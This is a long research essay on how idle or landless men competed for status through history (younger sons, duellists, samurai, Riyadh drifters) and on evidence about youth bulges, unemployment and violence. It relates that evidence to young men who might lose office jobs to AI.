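China opened new routes to success after 1905, through modern schools and foreign degrees. These did little for a farmer's son who had spent years studying the classics and could not afford to start again. A young man who can't find office work because of AI may have a similar problem if the new routes require startup money, family contacts or several more years of training.

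## What did men who did not need to work compete for?

Many men lived on inherited land or a ruler's payments and never needed a career, but they still competed for wives, office, land and a reputation for courage. Medieval knights and Portuguese noblemen often competed by fighting. Japan's samurai were also warriors, but for two and a half centuries they competed mostly over rank, conduct and learning. How such men competed depended largely on whether rulers let them fight one another and on what else earned respect. Most of them ranked above the people who worked, whereas men who lose their careers to AI might rank below people who still work.

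### Why idleness became honourable

The American economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), pointed out that custom in feudal Europe and Japan kept the upper classes out of ordinary productive work and reserved a few honourable occupations for them, above all war. Veblen traced this attitude to early communities in which some men hunted and fought while women and captives did the routine work. A trophy proved that a man was strong, and people came to associate such work with weakness and with having a master. Once families could accumulate property, wealth replaced trophies as the usual proof of success.

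Wealth earns respect only if other people can see it, and one way to show it is to live without working. Veblen called this "conspicuous leisure", and it could take a lot of effort. Nobody watches a gentleman all day, so he needs lasting evidence of his leisure, such as good manners, a knowledge of Latin or skill at breeding racehorses. A man who can quote Virgil must have had years to spare for study, and a farm labourer could not easily fake that knowledge.

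Veblen called displaying wealth through goods "conspicuous consumption." He included servants' uniforms and spacious quarters because they advertised the master's wealth. He thought spending displayed wealth better than leisure did in big cities, where strangers can see a man's coat but don't know how he spent the afternoon.

Veblen thought rivalry tended to make working people industrious and thrifty, because labour was their usual way of acquiring property. The same wish for rank could lead a man who did not need to work to practise fencing instead.

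Veblen wrote partly as a satirist and relied on anecdotes, including one about a French king who let a fire roast him because the servant who moved his chair was away. His account of early communities is mostly guesswork. Idleness does not always impress people, since many rich men now like to be known for working long hours.

### Landless younger sons

Noble families in much of western Europe came to leave their land to one son, usually the eldest, to keep the estate whole. His brothers had the same rank and training in arms, but poor prospects of land or marriage. According to *Parental Investment and Elite Family Structure in Preindustrial States* (Boone, 1986), the French historian Georges Duby called them the "spearhead of feudal aggression". Duby thought that the Church and rulers used the Crusades partly to send these men's violence abroad.

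Some younger sons made their names in sport. William Marshal, a younger son of a minor English nobleman, became famous in the tournaments of the 1170s and 1180s. These were mock battles fought across miles of countryside, and captured knights had to pay a ransom. Marshal claimed to have captured 500 knights. Few landless knights did nearly as well as Marshal, who married a rich heiress when he was about 43 and ended his life as regent of England.

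Duby's explanation of the Crusades has held up less well than his description of the younger sons. The historian Jonathan Riley-Smith found that crusading cost a knight several times his annual income, and that many crusaders were lords with land to lose.

Boone's own evidence on younger sons is more systematic. It comes from genealogies of more than 3,700 members of Portugal's 25 highest noble houses, born between about 1380 and 1580. After a war of succession in 1383–85, the new king had given his opponents' land to his supporters, most of them landless younger or illegitimate sons. Their families then grew much faster than the supply of estates and titles. The share of men with no title or at best a small military pension rose from 41 per cent in the first generation to 76 per cent by the fifth.

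By the mid-sixteenth century, nearly a quarter of Portuguese noblemen who reached adulthood died in war, at home or on campaign in Africa and India. About 35 per cent of adult noblewomen were entering convents by the end of the period, many because they lacked a dowry or a husband of high enough rank. A man's chances depended heavily on how many older brothers he had.

| Birth order | Men in the sample | Share who ever married | Average number of children who reached adulthood |
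|---|---|---|---|
| First son | 504 | 75% | 3.10 |
| Second son | 366 | 61% | 2.30 |
| Third son | 240 | 46% | 1.86 |
| Fourth or later | 261 | 39% | 1.66 |

Married younger sons had almost as many children as married eldest sons, so most of the gap in children came from men who never married. Deaths in war also rose with birth order. Eldest sons often fought in nearby Morocco in their youth and then came home to take their place in society. Younger sons were more likely to spend their whole careers at war, and those who died in war were more likely to die in India.

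Boone argues that the surplus of landless noblemen was a main force behind Portugal's expansion. It probably contributed, but the crown and the merchants also wanted gold and spices, and the sea route to India, which opened in 1498, exposed noblemen to new risks of death. The numbers of landless men and war deaths could have risen together by coincidence, since there are only five generations to compare. The differences between brothers are better evidence, because brothers grew up in the same family and lived through the same wars.

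Rich families in the Italian city-states of the time made their money in trade and finance, and could lose it within a generation without a capable person in charge. They usually divided their wealth roughly equally among their sons, who went to work in counting houses, often in their teens. An ambitious young Florentine could therefore try to outdo his rivals in business, whereas a third son in Lisbon had inherited little to trade with and had trained to fight.

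### Duelling as a test of character

From about 1500 to 1900, European gentlemen also risked their lives over insults. In *The taming of the duel*, Shoemaker (2002) studied accounts of duels in and around London between 1660 and 1800. More than a fifth of the men who fought with swords died, and another quarter were wounded. When pistols replaced swords in the late eighteenth century, the death rate fell to about a third of its earlier level. These rates are probably too high, because newspapers and diarists were less likely to mention duels in which nobody got hurt.

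Duels were also rare. Corfield reports in *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling* that Shoemaker identified 236 duels in the London area between 1660 and 1830, or fewer than 1.5 a year. The rate peaked at about 4.5 a year between 1776 and 1800.

Pistols were becoming more accurate, but the rules of duelling made it hard to hit anyone. A gentleman was not supposed to practise beforehand or take careful aim. He kept his pistol pointed at the ground until just before he fired, often at a signal such as a dropped handkerchief. In 72 of the 78 pistol duels for which Shoemaker knew the number of shots, each man fired only once or twice.

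The job of the seconds, the companions each man brought with him, changed as well. When the Duke of Buckingham and the Earl of Shrewsbury fought in 1668, each had two seconds who fought alongside him. All six men were wounded and two died. A century later, seconds were supposed to reconcile the two men, or at least stop them after a few shots. Shoemaker concludes that duellists had become less interested in defeating an opponent than in showing that they could stand still while being shot at. When the prime minister, William Pitt, fought the politician George Tierney in 1798, each man fired twice. Pitt aimed his second shot into the air, and the seconds announced that both men had behaved with perfect honour.

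Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, argue that duels tested a man's "social capital", meaning the friendships and reputation he had built up among other gentlemen. Powerful men gave government posts to people they trusted, and a man with a lot of social capital was safer to appoint because he had more to lose by cheating. But a patron could not easily tell who had built it up and who was pretending.

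A duel could separate well-connected men from impostors. In an invented example, a man who refuses a challenge loses his place in society, while a man who accepts has a 5 per cent chance of dying. If he values his life at £60,000, accepting costs him £3,000 on average. A well-connected man whose place is worth £10,000 will fight, but an impostor whose place is worth £1,000 will refuse and reveal himself. If the chance of dying were 20 per cent, the average cost would be £12,000 and neither man would fight, so the duel would no longer separate them. A marksmanship contest would also be a poor test, because it would favour good shots over trustworthy men. This may be why gentlemen frowned on aiming.

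The theory explains why men fought over trivial insults and why gentlemen refused to duel with people of lower rank. It also suggests that duelling should fade as governments stop filling posts through personal favour. England fits reasonably well, because its last recorded duel was in 1852 and the government began to replace patronage with exams over the next two decades. Prussia fits less well, because its gentlemen went on duelling until the First World War even though the state had examined its senior officials since the eighteenth century.

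English courts did little to end duelling, since judges and juries almost never punished a man severely for killing someone in a fair duel. But courts and newspapers gave men other ways to defend their reputations, and fewer people admired duellists. In the seventeenth century gentlemen fought in taverns and public squares. Later they went to parks and heaths, partly because bystanders kept trying to stop them. When two Americans fought in Hyde Park one summer morning, several swimmers ran naked from the lake to intervene. In 1844 the army amended its rules to say that an honourable man could offer or accept an apology. *Killing with Courtesy* (Banks, 2008) cites historians who attribute the decline of duelling to the growing middle class, which rejected the aristocratic idea of honour.

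Banks also cites a count of 3,918 duels in Italy between 1879 and 1899, in which only 20 people died. Italian gentlemen kept fighting duels even though only about one in 200 was fatal, so a contest can lose most of its danger and still bring honour.

### The samurai in a long peace

The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed Japan from 1603 to 1868, had defeated their main rivals by 1615. Japan then had almost no war for more than two centuries, apart from a rebellion in 1637–38. Samurai and their families, perhaps 6 per cent of the population, lived mostly on hereditary rice stipends from their lords. According to *Samurai Status, Class, and Bureaucracy*, the shogunate defined the samurai by hereditary rank, the rights to hold public office and bear arms, and privileged access to education.

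The sociologist Eiko Ikegami argues in *The Taming of the Samurai* (1995) that the state turned these warriors into a class of hereditary officials. The shogunate treated private violence as a crime and kept legitimate force for itself. According to Steele's (1996) review of the book, Ikegami argues that samurai honour came to depend less on violence and more on self-discipline, and less on a man's deeds than on his rank. Many samurai became administrators or scholars, and most lords eventually set up schools for them.

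Many samurai still admired violence. In 1701 the shogun ordered a lord to kill himself for drawing his sword in the shogun's castle. The lord's former retainers, now masterless samurai (*rōnin*), took revenge by killing the official he had attacked. The government ordered the avengers to kill themselves, which let them die with honour without excusing private revenge. They became heroes in plays and stories as the forty-seven *rōnin*. *Hagakure*, an early eighteenth-century guide to samurai conduct, praises readiness to die, but the man whose opinions it records never fought in a war.

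Steele points out that Ikegami covers almost seven centuries in about 300 pages, relies heavily on other historians' work and uses well-known texts. Stories and moral guides show what samurai admired, but they are weaker evidence of how most samurai lived.

The peace also depended on the samurai keeping their positions. When a lord died without an heir, the shogunate could take his land and leave his samurai without a master. After a group of these masterless samurai, called *rōnin*, plotted to overthrow the shogunate in 1651, it began to let dying lords adopt heirs, so fewer samurai lost their positions. The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, abolished those positions. In 1876 it replaced the samurai's stipends with government bonds and banned the wearing of swords in public. The next year about 30,000 men joined a rebellion in Satsuma, in the south-west, and the army took seven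 months to defeat them. Most former samurai did not rebel, and many found work in the new government, the police or the schools.

Some samurai helped to overthrow the shogunate in 1868. But the Satsuma rebellion suggests that taking away men's income and rank together can be more dangerous than leaving them idle.

### Guaranteed jobs and fast cars in the Gulf

The Gulf states used oil money to provide for their citizens, mainly by giving them jobs. Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 more than 60 per cent of working citizens in most of these states had public-sector jobs, and 90 per cent did in the United Arab Emirates. Guaranteed government jobs were widespread until oil prices crashed in 2014. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector workers, probably because their jobs are more secure, better paid and less demanding. Some youth unemployment arose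 partly because many young citizens preferred to wait for a government post rather than take a private job.

These jobs show that a government can give people work the market would not have created and keep them fairly content. They also make citizens dependent on the state. A man used to a well-paid public post may refuse ordinary wages, and he has little bargaining power if the government runs short of money.

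Men in the Gulf who want to stand out have many peaceful contests to enter. An Abu Dhabi television show, *Million's Poet*, offers large cash prizes for traditional poetry. At a Saudi camel festival in 2018, judges disqualified 12 camels from a beauty contest because of Botox injections. Veblen thought gentlemen bred racehorses for much the same reason, to stand out.

Some young men in Riyadh, the Saudi capital, preferred a more dangerous contest called drifting, in which they skidded cars sideways at high speed on the city's avenues. Pascal Menoret, who describes these drivers in *Joyriding in Riyadh* (2014), once drove in a procession of about a hundred cars that filled all four lanes of the ring road at 110 miles an hour. Fans and drivers made songs, online texts and videos about drifting. A young man with no useful connections could become well known for his skill and nerve.

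In The National's *Going nowhere fast*, Menoret said the drifters came from across society but mostly from its lower end, and often used stolen cars. He blamed exclusion and inequality. Many were young migrants from the countryside, and private guards kept lower-class youths out of shopping malls, cafes and even public libraries, where they might have met or impressed other people. Joyriding is therefore poor evidence of what men do when the state gives them a secure job, and better evidence of what men at the bottom of a rich country do when other people have the good positions.

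Menoret considers drifting political, because drivers defied the police and mocked a state that bases its legitimacy on property and consumer goods. Farquhar (2015), reviewing the book, is less sure. He notes that Menoret had only a few conversations with drifters, since most were impossible to approach and the secret police were following him. Farquhar gives more weight to the Saudi sociologist Salih al-Rumayh, who thought drifting was an opium of the downtrodden. If al-Rumayh was right, drifting may have calmed men who might otherwise have protested. Saudi youths did not rise up together in the Arab Spring, according to the French military research institute IRSEM. But the government also announced about $130 billion of extra spending in early 2011, including 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, so drifting may have had little to do with the lack of an uprising.

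The police cracked down, and newspapers called the drivers "street terrorists", a name some adopted with pride. Other drifters became preachers, who set up tents by the road and tried to save their former companions, who already trusted them. Preaching gave these men a new way to earn respect.

### What turned fighters into courtiers

*The Civilizing Process* (1939), by the sociologist Norbert Elias, gives the best-known explanation of how violent elites become peaceful. As kings took control of taxation and armed force, a nobleman could no longer raise his rank by seizing his neighbour's castle. He had to win favour at court, where a man who controlled his temper and read other people's intentions did better than a brawler. Over generations, nobles came to feel ashamed of behaviour their ancestors had enjoyed. Elias later argued that English gentlemen turned rough pastimes into sports with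 fixed rules as they learned to settle political quarrels in Parliament.

Deaths in battle among European noblemen fell, as Elias's theory would predict. By one estimate, based on the time of year when they died, about 30 per cent died in battle before 1550 and fewer than 5 per cent afterwards. But many nobles may simply have left the fighting to professional soldiers.

American evidence also suggests that stronger governments reduce private violence. Jensen and Ramey (2020), in *Going postal*, compared states in the nineteenth century and found fewer duels where there were more post offices, their measure of the federal government's reach. But post offices may also have brought trade and newspapers, either of which could have given men other ways to settle disputes.

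London is harder to fit into Elias's account. Eighteenth-century England already had a strong government, yet Shoemaker found complaints throughout the century that duelling was fashionable. Polite society had created a new kind of gentleman, whose rank depended on money and manners rather than land, and who could prove he belonged by fighting a duel. Army officers had similar reasons to fight, and their numbers were growing. Good manners and duelling therefore spread together until gentlemen no longer needed to fight to be taken seriously.

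Control of force does not explain what men do instead of fighting, either. Portugal's king could send landless noblemen to India because he wanted soldiers there and their families honoured war. Japan's rulers did not need soldiers, so they offered samurai official posts and schooling, much as China offered its civil service exam. Inheritance rules mattered too. A family that gave everything to one son left its other sons ambitious and with nothing to lose. By contrast, Japan's adoption rule of 1651 kept whole groups of samurai in their posts.

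### Few men at the top, or many at the bottom?

Leisured aristocrats are a poor guide to the effects of AI in one respect, because they were few and most of them ranked above the people who worked. A lord could enjoy his idleness because peasants had to defer to him. Veblen's theory implies that leisure impresses people only while most of them can't afford it. If nobody could find a job, free time would not distinguish one man from another. If some people still worked, a man without a job might look like someone nobody wanted to hire.

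Retirees and lottery winners avoid much of this problem because they usually chose whether to stop working. Younger sons and Riyadh's joyriders are probably more like men displaced by AI, because they could see wealth around them but had little chance of a good position. They also took the greatest risks. A basic income might pay a man's rent and still leave him unable to marry, as some younger sons were even with a noble name and a lord to feed them.

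Only a few thousand courtiers could compete for Louis XIV's attention, and even the samurai were a small share of the population, supported by land taxes. A country could not give millions of young men posts at court. It could have many thousands of sports clubs, choirs and local contests, but these would help only if people outside them cared who won.

In other ways, aristocrats make the danger look worse than it might be. Knights and samurai trained with weapons from childhood, and their families expected them to be brave in battle. A 22-year-old who has spent his life in classrooms would find it much harder to start a war, and most rich countries already have the police and courts that medieval kings were still trying to build. People also remember crusaders and duellists better than squires who hunted and collected beetles, so idle men may have been more peaceful than their reputation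 suggests.

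## Do large numbers of young men cause wars?

Younger sons and masterless samurai were small minorities. Many political scientists think a government is in more danger when young adults make up a very large share of the population, and such countries did have more armed conflict in the second half of the twentieth century. But that evidence is about countries with many young men, while the concern with AI is that it might leave young men without work. Researchers found that insurgent attacks in three war zones tended to fall when unemployment rose. The countries adopting AI fastest also have relatively small shares of young people, although some countries with younger populations depend on office work that AI could take over.

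### What counts as a youth bulge

A youth bulge is an unusually large share of young people in the adult population. The political scientist Henrik Urdal, who has done much of the research on the subject, measures it as the share of people aged 15 or over who are 15 to 24. In 2000 that share was about 15 per cent in a typical rich country and at least 35 per cent in 44 developing countries.

Other researchers divided the number of young people by the whole population, including children, and found no link with civil war. Including children can hide differences between countries. For example, two countries of 100 people could each have 20 people aged 15 to 24, but one could have 45 children and 35 older adults, and the other 25 children and 55 older adults. Young people would make up 20 per cent of the population in both, but 36 per cent of adults in the first and 27 per cent in the second.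 Urdal prefers to divide by the number of adults because a young man competes for jobs with older adults, not with children.

In *The Devil in the Demographics*, Urdal (2004) used the same data to measure young people as a share of adults and as a share of the whole population. When he counted only adults, each extra percentage point of young people was associated with about 7 per cent more risk of conflict, and the result was very unlikely to be due to chance. When he counted everyone, the link was less certain. If no link existed, a result that strong would turn up by chance about nine times in a hundred. Urdal called it clearly insignificant, but it is too close to the usual cut-off of five in a hundred to rule out a link.

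### Why numbers might matter

One explanation is opportunity cost. A rebel army has to offer recruits something better than they could get elsewhere, so it can offer less where young men have poor prospects. A large generation gives it more potential recruits, and their prospects tend to be worse because they compete for work with so many people their own age.

The other explanation is grievance. Schools and employers that had room for a smaller generation don't have room for a larger one, so young people who expected a place don't get one. The historian Herbert Moller argued in 1968 that the Nazis rose partly because the Depression hit the largest generation of young Germans ever.

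The two explanations differ on the effects of education and a basic income. The economist Paul Collier expects schooling to discourage rebellion, because an educated man gives up a better wage to join. Urdal replies that schooling also raises a man's expectations, so he feels unemployment more keenly. If a basic income replaced a man's wage, and he kept it however he spent his days, he would give up less by joining a rebellion than when he had a job. The payment would deter him only if he expected to lose it when caught.

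### Urdal's study of 1950 to 2000

Urdal (2006), in *A Clash of Generations?*, studied the outbreak of armed conflicts inside countries between 1950 and 2000. A conflict counted if a government fought an organised opponent and at least 25 people died in battle in a year. Urdal reported the size of the effect in a 2012 paper for the United Nations with the same title. Each extra percentage point of young people among adults raised the risk of conflict by a little over 4 per cent, after allowing for the country's level of development, political system and earlier conflicts. These increases compound, so a country where young people made up 35 per cent of adults had about two and a half times the risk of a country with the age structure typical of rich countries. Countries with a large share of young people among adults also had more terrorism and rioting between 1984 and 1995.

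Even if a large youth bulge makes an outbreak two and a half times as likely, the risk in any one year is still small. The data for the 2004 paper contain about one outbreak for every 37 years of a country's history. If a country with few young people had a 1 per cent chance of an outbreak each year, a country with a large bulge would have a 2.5 per cent chance and could expect about 40 years between outbreaks.

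In *Youth Bulges, Urbanization, and Conflict* (2009), an article from the American population research group PRB, Urdal said that youth bulges raised the risk of small conflicts but not of civil wars or other high-intensity conflicts. Small conflicts kill between 25 and 1,000 people in battle, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace institute where he worked.

The link may also have weakened. When Urdal split the data in the 2004 paper, youth bulges clearly raised the risk from 1950 to 1989 but made no clear difference from 1990 to 2000. The second period is only eleven years, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

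Urdal's findings about when youth bulges are most dangerous changed between versions. In the 2004 version, youth bulges were more dangerous when the economy was shrinking, and the political system made no difference. In the 2006 version, they raised the risk of armed conflict most in harsh autocracies and full democracies, and economic decline increased their effect only on terrorism. Economic decline is the closest of these conditions to mass unemployment, so the findings are a weak basis for predicting what would happen if AI destroyed jobs.

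### Is it the young men, or the countries they live in?

Countries with many young adults tend to be poor, and poor countries have more wars for other reasons, which makes it hard to tell whether large numbers of young adults cause wars. Flückiger and Ludwig's *Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict* uses past droughts in sub-Saharan Africa to avoid this problem. A drought affects how many babies are born and survive that year, and therefore how many teenagers a country has 15 to 19 years later. Droughts that long ago have little to do with how well the current government runs the country.

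Flückiger and Ludwig found that a country was 2.3 percentage points more likely to be in conflict, and 1.2 points more likely to see one start, when it had 1 per cent more people aged 15 to 19. At that rate, a 10 per cent larger generation would raise the chance of being in conflict by 23 points. That seems too much, so the study is better evidence that an effect exists than of its size. Drought can also leave the survivors poorer, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because it should make small generations more rebellious.

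They found no such link for the age groups on either side, 10 to 14 and 20 to 24. That makes the study less relevant to AI, because graduates looking for a first job are mostly in their early twenties. An earlier working paper, *Youth Bulge and Mid-Life Moderation* (Ludwig, 2013), argued that the risk falls again once a large generation of men reaches its mid-forties, and that better economic prospects weaken the effect of a large young generation.

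The political scientists Omar Yair and Dan Miodownik found in *Youth Bulge and Civil War* (2016) that youth bulges raised the risk of non-ethnic civil wars but not of ethnic ones. They think this is because a large generation harms its own members' economic prospects. An uprising by men whom AI had shut out of work would presumably be non-ethnic, so the youth bulge theory may apply to AI even though it explains fewer wars than its supporters once thought.

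Schooling seems to reduce the danger. Urdal and Bilal Barakat studied 120 countries between 1970 and 2000, and found that large numbers of young men raised the risk of conflict more where few men had secondary education. They found no sign that rapid growth in secondary or higher education produced a dangerous surplus of educated people. But Urdal's 2006 study found that terrorism was more common where a youth bulge coincided with fast growth in higher education. The findings may differ because a few disappointed graduates can carry out a terrorist attack, while a civil war takes many more people.

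Evidence from within countries is mixed. In a study of 27 Indian states, Urdal found more armed conflict in those with more young people. But he and Kristian Hoelscher also studied 55 large cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2006, and cities with more young men did not generally have more protests, riots or political violence. If crowds of frustrated young men were the main reason that countries with more young men have more conflict, cities with more young men should have more unrest too.

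### Unemployment and attacks in three war zones

If unemployed men are cheap to recruit, insurgents should attack more when and where unemployment is higher. In *Do Working Men Rebel?*, Berman, Callen and colleagues (2010) tested this in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines because most aid meant to reduce political violence was based on the same idea. They matched surveys of unemployment with military records of attacks on government forces and their allies. The Iraqi records alone listed 148,546 attacks between February 2004 and December 2007.

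The researchers compared each area with itself at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between areas, such as terrain or religion. In all three countries, attacks tended to fall when unemployment rose. In Iraq, a rise of ten percentage points in a district's unemployment rate went with about 0.07 fewer attacks per 1,000 people each quarter, compared with an average of 0.26. The results for Iraq and Afghanistan could each be due to chance, but the result for the Philippines is much less likely to be. Together, the three results make it very unlikely that attacks rose with unemployment.

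Afghan districts with high unemployment had slightly more attacks than other districts with a similar ethnic make-up. But when unemployment rose in a given district, attacks there did not increase. A researcher who only compared districts with each other would have concluded that unemployment led to more attacks.

Berman and colleagues suggested several reasons for the result. Insurgents may fight harder over prosperous places because there is more to seize. In Colombia, for example, violence in oil-producing areas grew when the price of oil rose. Checkpoints and blast walls may keep out bombers but also keep farmers from reaching the market, so attacks fall as jobs disappear. Informers may also be cheaper when people are short of money, which would help soldiers find insurgents.

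To choose between these, the researchers looked at how often insurgents attacked soldiers without killing civilians, which was about 92 per cent of the time in Iraq. In crowded districts, a larger share of attacks killed civilians when unemployment was higher, and the Philippine data showed a similar pattern overall. That fits the idea that checkpoints or informers were forcing insurgents to use cruder methods, such as bombs set off by a passing vehicle rather than by someone watching. The data could not show whether checkpoints or informers mattered more.

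These findings don't show that unemployment makes men peaceful. It may still have pushed some men to join the insurgents, while security measures prevented more attacks than those men carried out. But the findings do weaken the assumption that insurgents are short of recruits. Planting roadside bombs takes few people, and they can do it while holding other jobs.

Research from rural Colombia, cited by Berman and colleagues, supports the opportunity-cost theory. Insurgent violence there fell when farmers' crops fetched higher prices. But they also cite a study of Palestinian suicide attacks that, like their own, found fewer attacks when unemployment was higher. The surveys Berman and colleagues used covered workers of all ages, so they don't show what happened to young men in particular. Foreign troops were also patrolling Baghdad, so the findings there may not apply to unemployed men in a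 city like Birmingham.

### Numerous men and idle men

We can learn little about idleness from Urdal's studies because his models include the number of young adults but not how many of them have work. He used economic growth as a rough substitute and acknowledged that youth unemployment might have been a better measure. If AI put half of a country's young men out of work but the economy kept growing at the same rate, Urdal's main model would predict no change in the risk of war.

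Age structure alone does not show how many young people are idle. If young people make up 35 per cent of a country's adults and a tenth of them are idle, idle young people are 3.5 per cent of all adults. In a country where young people make up only 15 per cent of adults but a quarter of them are idle, the figure is 3.75 per cent. A regression on age structure cannot show whether the second country is in as much danger as the first. *Rebellious Youth*, Gerling's study of 119 countries, comes closest to combining age structure and idleness. Gerling argues that a youth bulge is dangerous mainly where young people have trouble getting into the labour market.

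After the 2008 financial crisis, youth unemployment passed 50 per cent in Spain and Greece, where only about one adult in nine was under 25. Both countries had large protests and new political parties, but no armed conflict. Many of the unemployed could live with their parents, and others moved abroad for work.

Predictions of conflict based on age structure have a mixed record. In the 2004 paper, Urdal listed 14 countries that looked vulnerable in 2000, and Yemen, Côte d'Ivoire, Niger and Burkina Faso were among those that later had armed conflicts. But he thought Syria was less at risk than its youth bulge and weak economy suggested, because its government was so autocratic. Syria's civil war, one of the worst of the century, began in 2011. In 2012 Urdal expected population changes to cut the risk of conflict in sub-Saharan Africa by 40 per cent by 2050. By 2016 a larger proportion of youthful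 countries had an internal conflict than in any of the previous twenty years, according to the website New Security Beat.

### The countries adopting AI are mostly old

Rich, ageing countries have generally taken up AI fastest. The table gives the share of young people among adults in 2000, from Urdal's 2004 paper. The last column shows what the risk would be, based on his later estimate, if countries differed only in age. The risk rises by 4.7 per cent with each percentage point above 15, so at 35 per cent it is two and a half times as high as at 15 per cent.

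| Country | People aged 15–24 as share of adults, 2000 | Implied risk of conflict (15% = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 1.0 |
| United States | 17.1% | 1.1 |
| China | 20.7% | 1.3 |
| India | 28.2% | 1.8 |
| Indonesia | 28.5% | 1.9 |
| Kenya | 39.8% | 3.1 |
| Zambia | 42.1% | 3.5 |

By the mid-2020s, young people's share of the adult population had fallen to roughly 16 per cent in the United States, 13 per cent in China and 11 per cent in Japan and South Korea.

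A small generation should be less prone to war for two reasons. It has fewer potential recruits, and its members normally have better job prospects because employers have fewer young people to choose from. AI would not change the number of recruits, but it could remove the advantage in the job market. For example, a young man in Seoul might belong to a very small generation and still find that firms no longer hire beginners.

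Older countries have fewer conflicts and coups. New Security Beat reports that the share of countries with an internal conflict stayed below 10 per cent among those with a median age between 35.6 and 45.5, a range that includes Britain, China and the United States. *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d'État* (Cincotta, 2023) found that successful coups were most likely where half the population was younger than about 20. But older countries are also usually richer and better governed, and these studies cannot show how much of the difference is due to age alone. Cincotta also points out that no country has yet gone far into the oldest stage, when a shrinking workforce must support many retired people.

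Urdal notes that many of the wars that broke out as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia collapsed in the early 1990s were in countries with exceptionally few young people. The United States, by contrast, had riots and bombings but no civil war around 1970, when young people made up about a quarter of its adults, a far larger share than today. The smaller share today makes a mass uprising less likely, but it would do little to stop a few dozen men from planting bombs.

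### Younger countries with office jobs to lose

AI could also destroy jobs in countries with younger populations. Workers in India and the Philippines do a lot of office work for foreign firms, including answering customers' calls and writing software. In the mid-2020s, people aged 15 to 24 made up roughly a quarter of adults in both countries.

The Philippine call-centre industry employs nearly two million people. If AI eliminated half of those jobs, about 1 per cent of the country's adults would be out of work, and many more would lose a relative's wages. But the workers are mostly educated city dwellers, and many are women. The country's communist and Muslim insurgents have relied more on poor rural areas. Barakat and Urdal's work on schooling and the study of 55 cities both suggest that these workers would be unlikely to join a rebel army.

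Young men whose work loses value because of AI might be more likely to protest, as educated unemployed people did in the Arab Spring. Colin Kahl, whom Urdal cites, argued that educated young people in Kenyan cities turned against the state when unemployment reached them in the late 1980s. In June 2024 thousands of young Kenyans protested against higher taxes, and some broke into parliament. Police killed dozens of people, and the president withdrew the tax bill. AI did not cause these protests, but many educated young Kenyans look for online work from foreign clients, and AI can do a growing share of it.

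The effect on people who have not started work yet may be larger. Many poor countries hoped to employ their growing number of graduates in services for richer countries. According to Urdal, countries in East and Southeast Asia that had large young generations avoided conflict partly by providing education and jobs. AI could make it harder for other countries to do the same.

Emigration has also relieved the pressure. Moller thought nineteenth-century Europe avoided trouble from its large young generations partly because so many people could leave for America. Urdal cites a survey from the early 2000s in which almost half of young Arabs wanted to emigrate because of worries about jobs and education. If AI reduces the demand for foreign programmers and clerks in rich countries, fewer educated young people will be able to leave, although ageing countries will probably still need nurses and carers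 from abroad.

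## Does giving young men work, money or training reduce violence?

Work, training and therapy have reduced crime in several randomised trials, mainly among the small number of men most likely to commit it. Money alone did much less in the trials that tested it separately. Because these trials assign help by lottery, later differences between the groups should come from the help itself. They are the best evidence on what governments could do for young men shut out of careers by AI. But most participants were poor and lived in places where a job was still worth having.

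### Ex-fighters who learned to farm

Liberia's civil wars ended in 2003, but six years later thousands of former fighters still made a living in remote areas from illegal mining, logging and rubber tapping. The charity Action on Armed Violence offered some of them three or four months at a residential farming school, with counselling and classes on handling anger. Graduates also got about $125 worth of supplies and help finding land. The programme cost about $1,275 per man.

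Blattman and Annan (2014), in *Can employment reduce lawlessness and rebellion?*, studied 1,123 men. A lottery offered 57 per cent of them a place in a training programme. The men's average age was 30, and about three-quarters had belonged to an armed faction. Fourteen months after the training, those who had attended spent about four more hours a week farming than similar men who had not, and 3.7 fewer hours on illegal work, nearly a quarter less. They also seemed to earn about $12 more a month. Few gave up illegal work completely. Most men had several sources of income, and farming became a larger one.

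During the follow-up survey, war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and both sides looked for Liberian recruits. In the comparison group, 10 per cent of men planned to move towards the border and 8 per cent said they would go for $1,000. The trained men were about half as likely to say they would go for that sum. They also showed about a quarter fewer of 12 signs of interest in joining, such as attending a secret meeting. No one in the study is known to have joined before the war ended.

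The men who chose to raise pigs or poultry never received their animals, because the charity could not get any. It promised them $100 instead, about a month's earnings for a man in the comparison group, but gave no date. Anyone who left for a mine or the border risked missing the payment. J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia* reports that men waiting for the money did 32 per cent fewer hours of illegal work than the comparison group, while men who had received their supplies did 15 per cent fewer. The waiting men also showed less interest in the war, even though they spent hardly any more time farming than the comparison group. The lottery does not guarantee a fair comparison here, because the men chose animals themselves, but that choice was unrelated to nearly everything else the researchers measured.

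The programme did not make the men less aggressive. They got into as many angry disputes as before, kept similar friends and approved of violence about as much. They were more likely to admit taking other people's belongings, though few did. Many still quoted slogans from the classes a year later, and 23 per cent of graduates said the classes changed their lives more than any other part of the programme. Better prospects seem to have made mercenary work less tempting without affecting the kind of quarrels over insults that Wilson and Daly described in Detroit.

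### Therapy and $200 in Monrovia

*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) followed 999 men from Liberia's capital who were involved in crime such as drug dealing and robbery. Their average age was 25. One lottery offered half the men eight weeks of group therapy, and a second gave half the men $200.

Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice harmful automatic thoughts and practise reacting differently. Former fighters and criminals led therapy groups that met three times a week. The leaders taught men to control their anger, plan ahead and think of themselves as ordinary members of society instead of outcasts. The men practised these skills in real situations between sessions. The therapy cost about $189 per man.

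The researchers combined seven measures, including theft, fighting, drug selling and carrying a weapon, into one index of antisocial behaviour. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group's score differed from that of men who received neither therapy nor the $200. A fall of 0.25 would move a man from the middle of the group to about 40th out of 100, with the best behaved man ranked first.

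| Treatment | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.20 (borderline) |
| $200 only | −0.08 (could be chance) | +0.13 (could be chance) | −0.08 (could be chance) |
| Therapy and $200 | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

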